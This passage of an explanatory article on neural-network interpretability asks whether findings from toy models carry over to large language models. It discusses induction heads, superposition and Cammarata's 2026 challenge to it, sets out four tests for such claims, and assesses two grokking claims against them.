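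The agreement is less impressive than some of the figures make it look. The scores over training had an average correlation of 0.95 between models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads direct their attention, not what the models use them for. All the models shared the same basic design and training text. Trott chose this easy case deliberately, because findings that don't carry over between such similar models are unlikely to carry over between less similar ones.

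Trott considers induction heads a better candidate for a general finding. Across models they do the same job, form at similar stages of training, depend on the same kind of earlier head, and occupy similar relative depths. There is also a reason to expect them, because copying from earlier text helps a model predict the next token. There is no comparable reason to expect a language model to learn what a small network learns from a table of remainders. The number circles in the two kinds of network have similar geometry, but there is little evidence that they form in the same way.

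### The precedent of superposition

The idea of superposition shows what can go wrong when one reasons from a toy model to a large one. Researchers had found single neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation, called superposition, is that when a network has more features to represent than neurons, the features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this can happen.

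Suppose a network must store five features in two numbers. It can treat them as coordinates and assign each feature a direction, a fifth of a turn from the next. To read off a feature, it measures how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1.00 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false signals and leaves 0.69 for feature 1.

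The trick fails if features 1 and 3 are present together. Each then has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2 has a reading of 0.62 despite being absent. After the subtraction, only the absent feature remains. Sharing therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks do store features in this way when each feature is rare. But they had designed the data with rare features, more features than dimensions, and features of unequal importance. They warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". According to a passage quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, they considered agreement with observations of mixed neurons their best evidence that the toy model was useful. Many researchers then studied large networks with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate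 the features that superposition supposedly mixes.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the observations. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks, and had helped collect some of the original evidence. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026).

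Cammarata also trained versions of an image network over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, and did not mix unrelated things. *推翻一切！* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), a Chinese-language article about the essay, describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were easy to interpret but broader, and one of them covered curves that ten separate neurons had detected before the cut. If lack of room causes superposition, each of the remaining neurons should have mixed unrelated things.

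The toy experiments show what small networks do under certain conditions, and these results do not contradict them. The dispute is about whether neurons in large networks meet those conditions. Mixed neurons are consistent with the theory of superposition, but they are weak evidence for it if ordinary shapes or categories could also explain them.

Later work on language models partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's internal activity at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron shared by unrelated features should do this often, because it adds the same pattern, at varying strength, whichever feature activates it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, without a sparse autoencoder, about 100 neurons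 were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of verb agreement.

Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. The figure depends on what counts as one function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, accept in the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that some neurons really mix meanings. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

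The toy result may also hold for only some parts of a large network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. This is plausible because the toy model's compressed middle layer only adds up weighted inputs, as the residual stream does, and has no cut-off for negative totals.

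### Four tests for a claim

Before a claim about small networks is extended to large ones, one should check that whatever produces the effect in the small network is also present in the large one. The superposition model, for example, assumes that each feature has its own direction and that moving further in this direction means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a direction in language models that breaks this assumption, because adding it at four different strengths steered a model towards four different tasks.

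Researchers should also follow the effect through intermediate sizes, because comparing one tiny network with one huge one cannot show a trend. Tigges and colleagues found that removing about 92% of the neuron activity on each token in a model with 35 billion parameters raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

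The small network should also lead to a risky prediction, one that would probably turn out false if the claim were wrong. Squeezing a layer to ten neurons was a risky test of superposition, while looking for more mixed neurons was not much of one.

Finally, researchers should test the claim causally in the large model, by altering the part in question and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the claim implies. Finding the right structure is not enough. GPT-2 arranged the weekdays in a circle but could hardly do arithmetic with them.

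Two claims from research on grokking fare very differently:

| Test | Language models use circles to add small numbers | A large model that has overfitted will generalise if training continues long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conditions | Partly met: the last digit of a sum wraps around, but the sum does not | Not met in pretraining, which repeats little text |
| Intermediate sizes | Number representations are similar from 124 million to 671 billion parameters | In Song and Ye's networks, the delay faded as data and model grew together |
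| Risky prediction | Inserting only the helix into GPT-J restored most of its support for the right answer | 60 passes through multiplication problems did not help GPT-3 with larger ones |
| Causal check | Switching off 28 units in Llama cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24% | Nobody has identified a circuit to alter |

The claim about circles passes, though the causal evidence comes from models with up to about eight billion parameters. The stronger claim that language models add in the same way as the algebra networks fails, because Llama does calendar arithmetic differently.

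The claim about longer training fails, although no experiment has refuted it outright. The GPT-3 runs did not test grokking in the original sense, and the claim might still hold for a large model trained for many passes over a small, specialised dataset. For now, an engineer whose large model has overfitted has more reason to add data or strengthen regularisation than to keep training.
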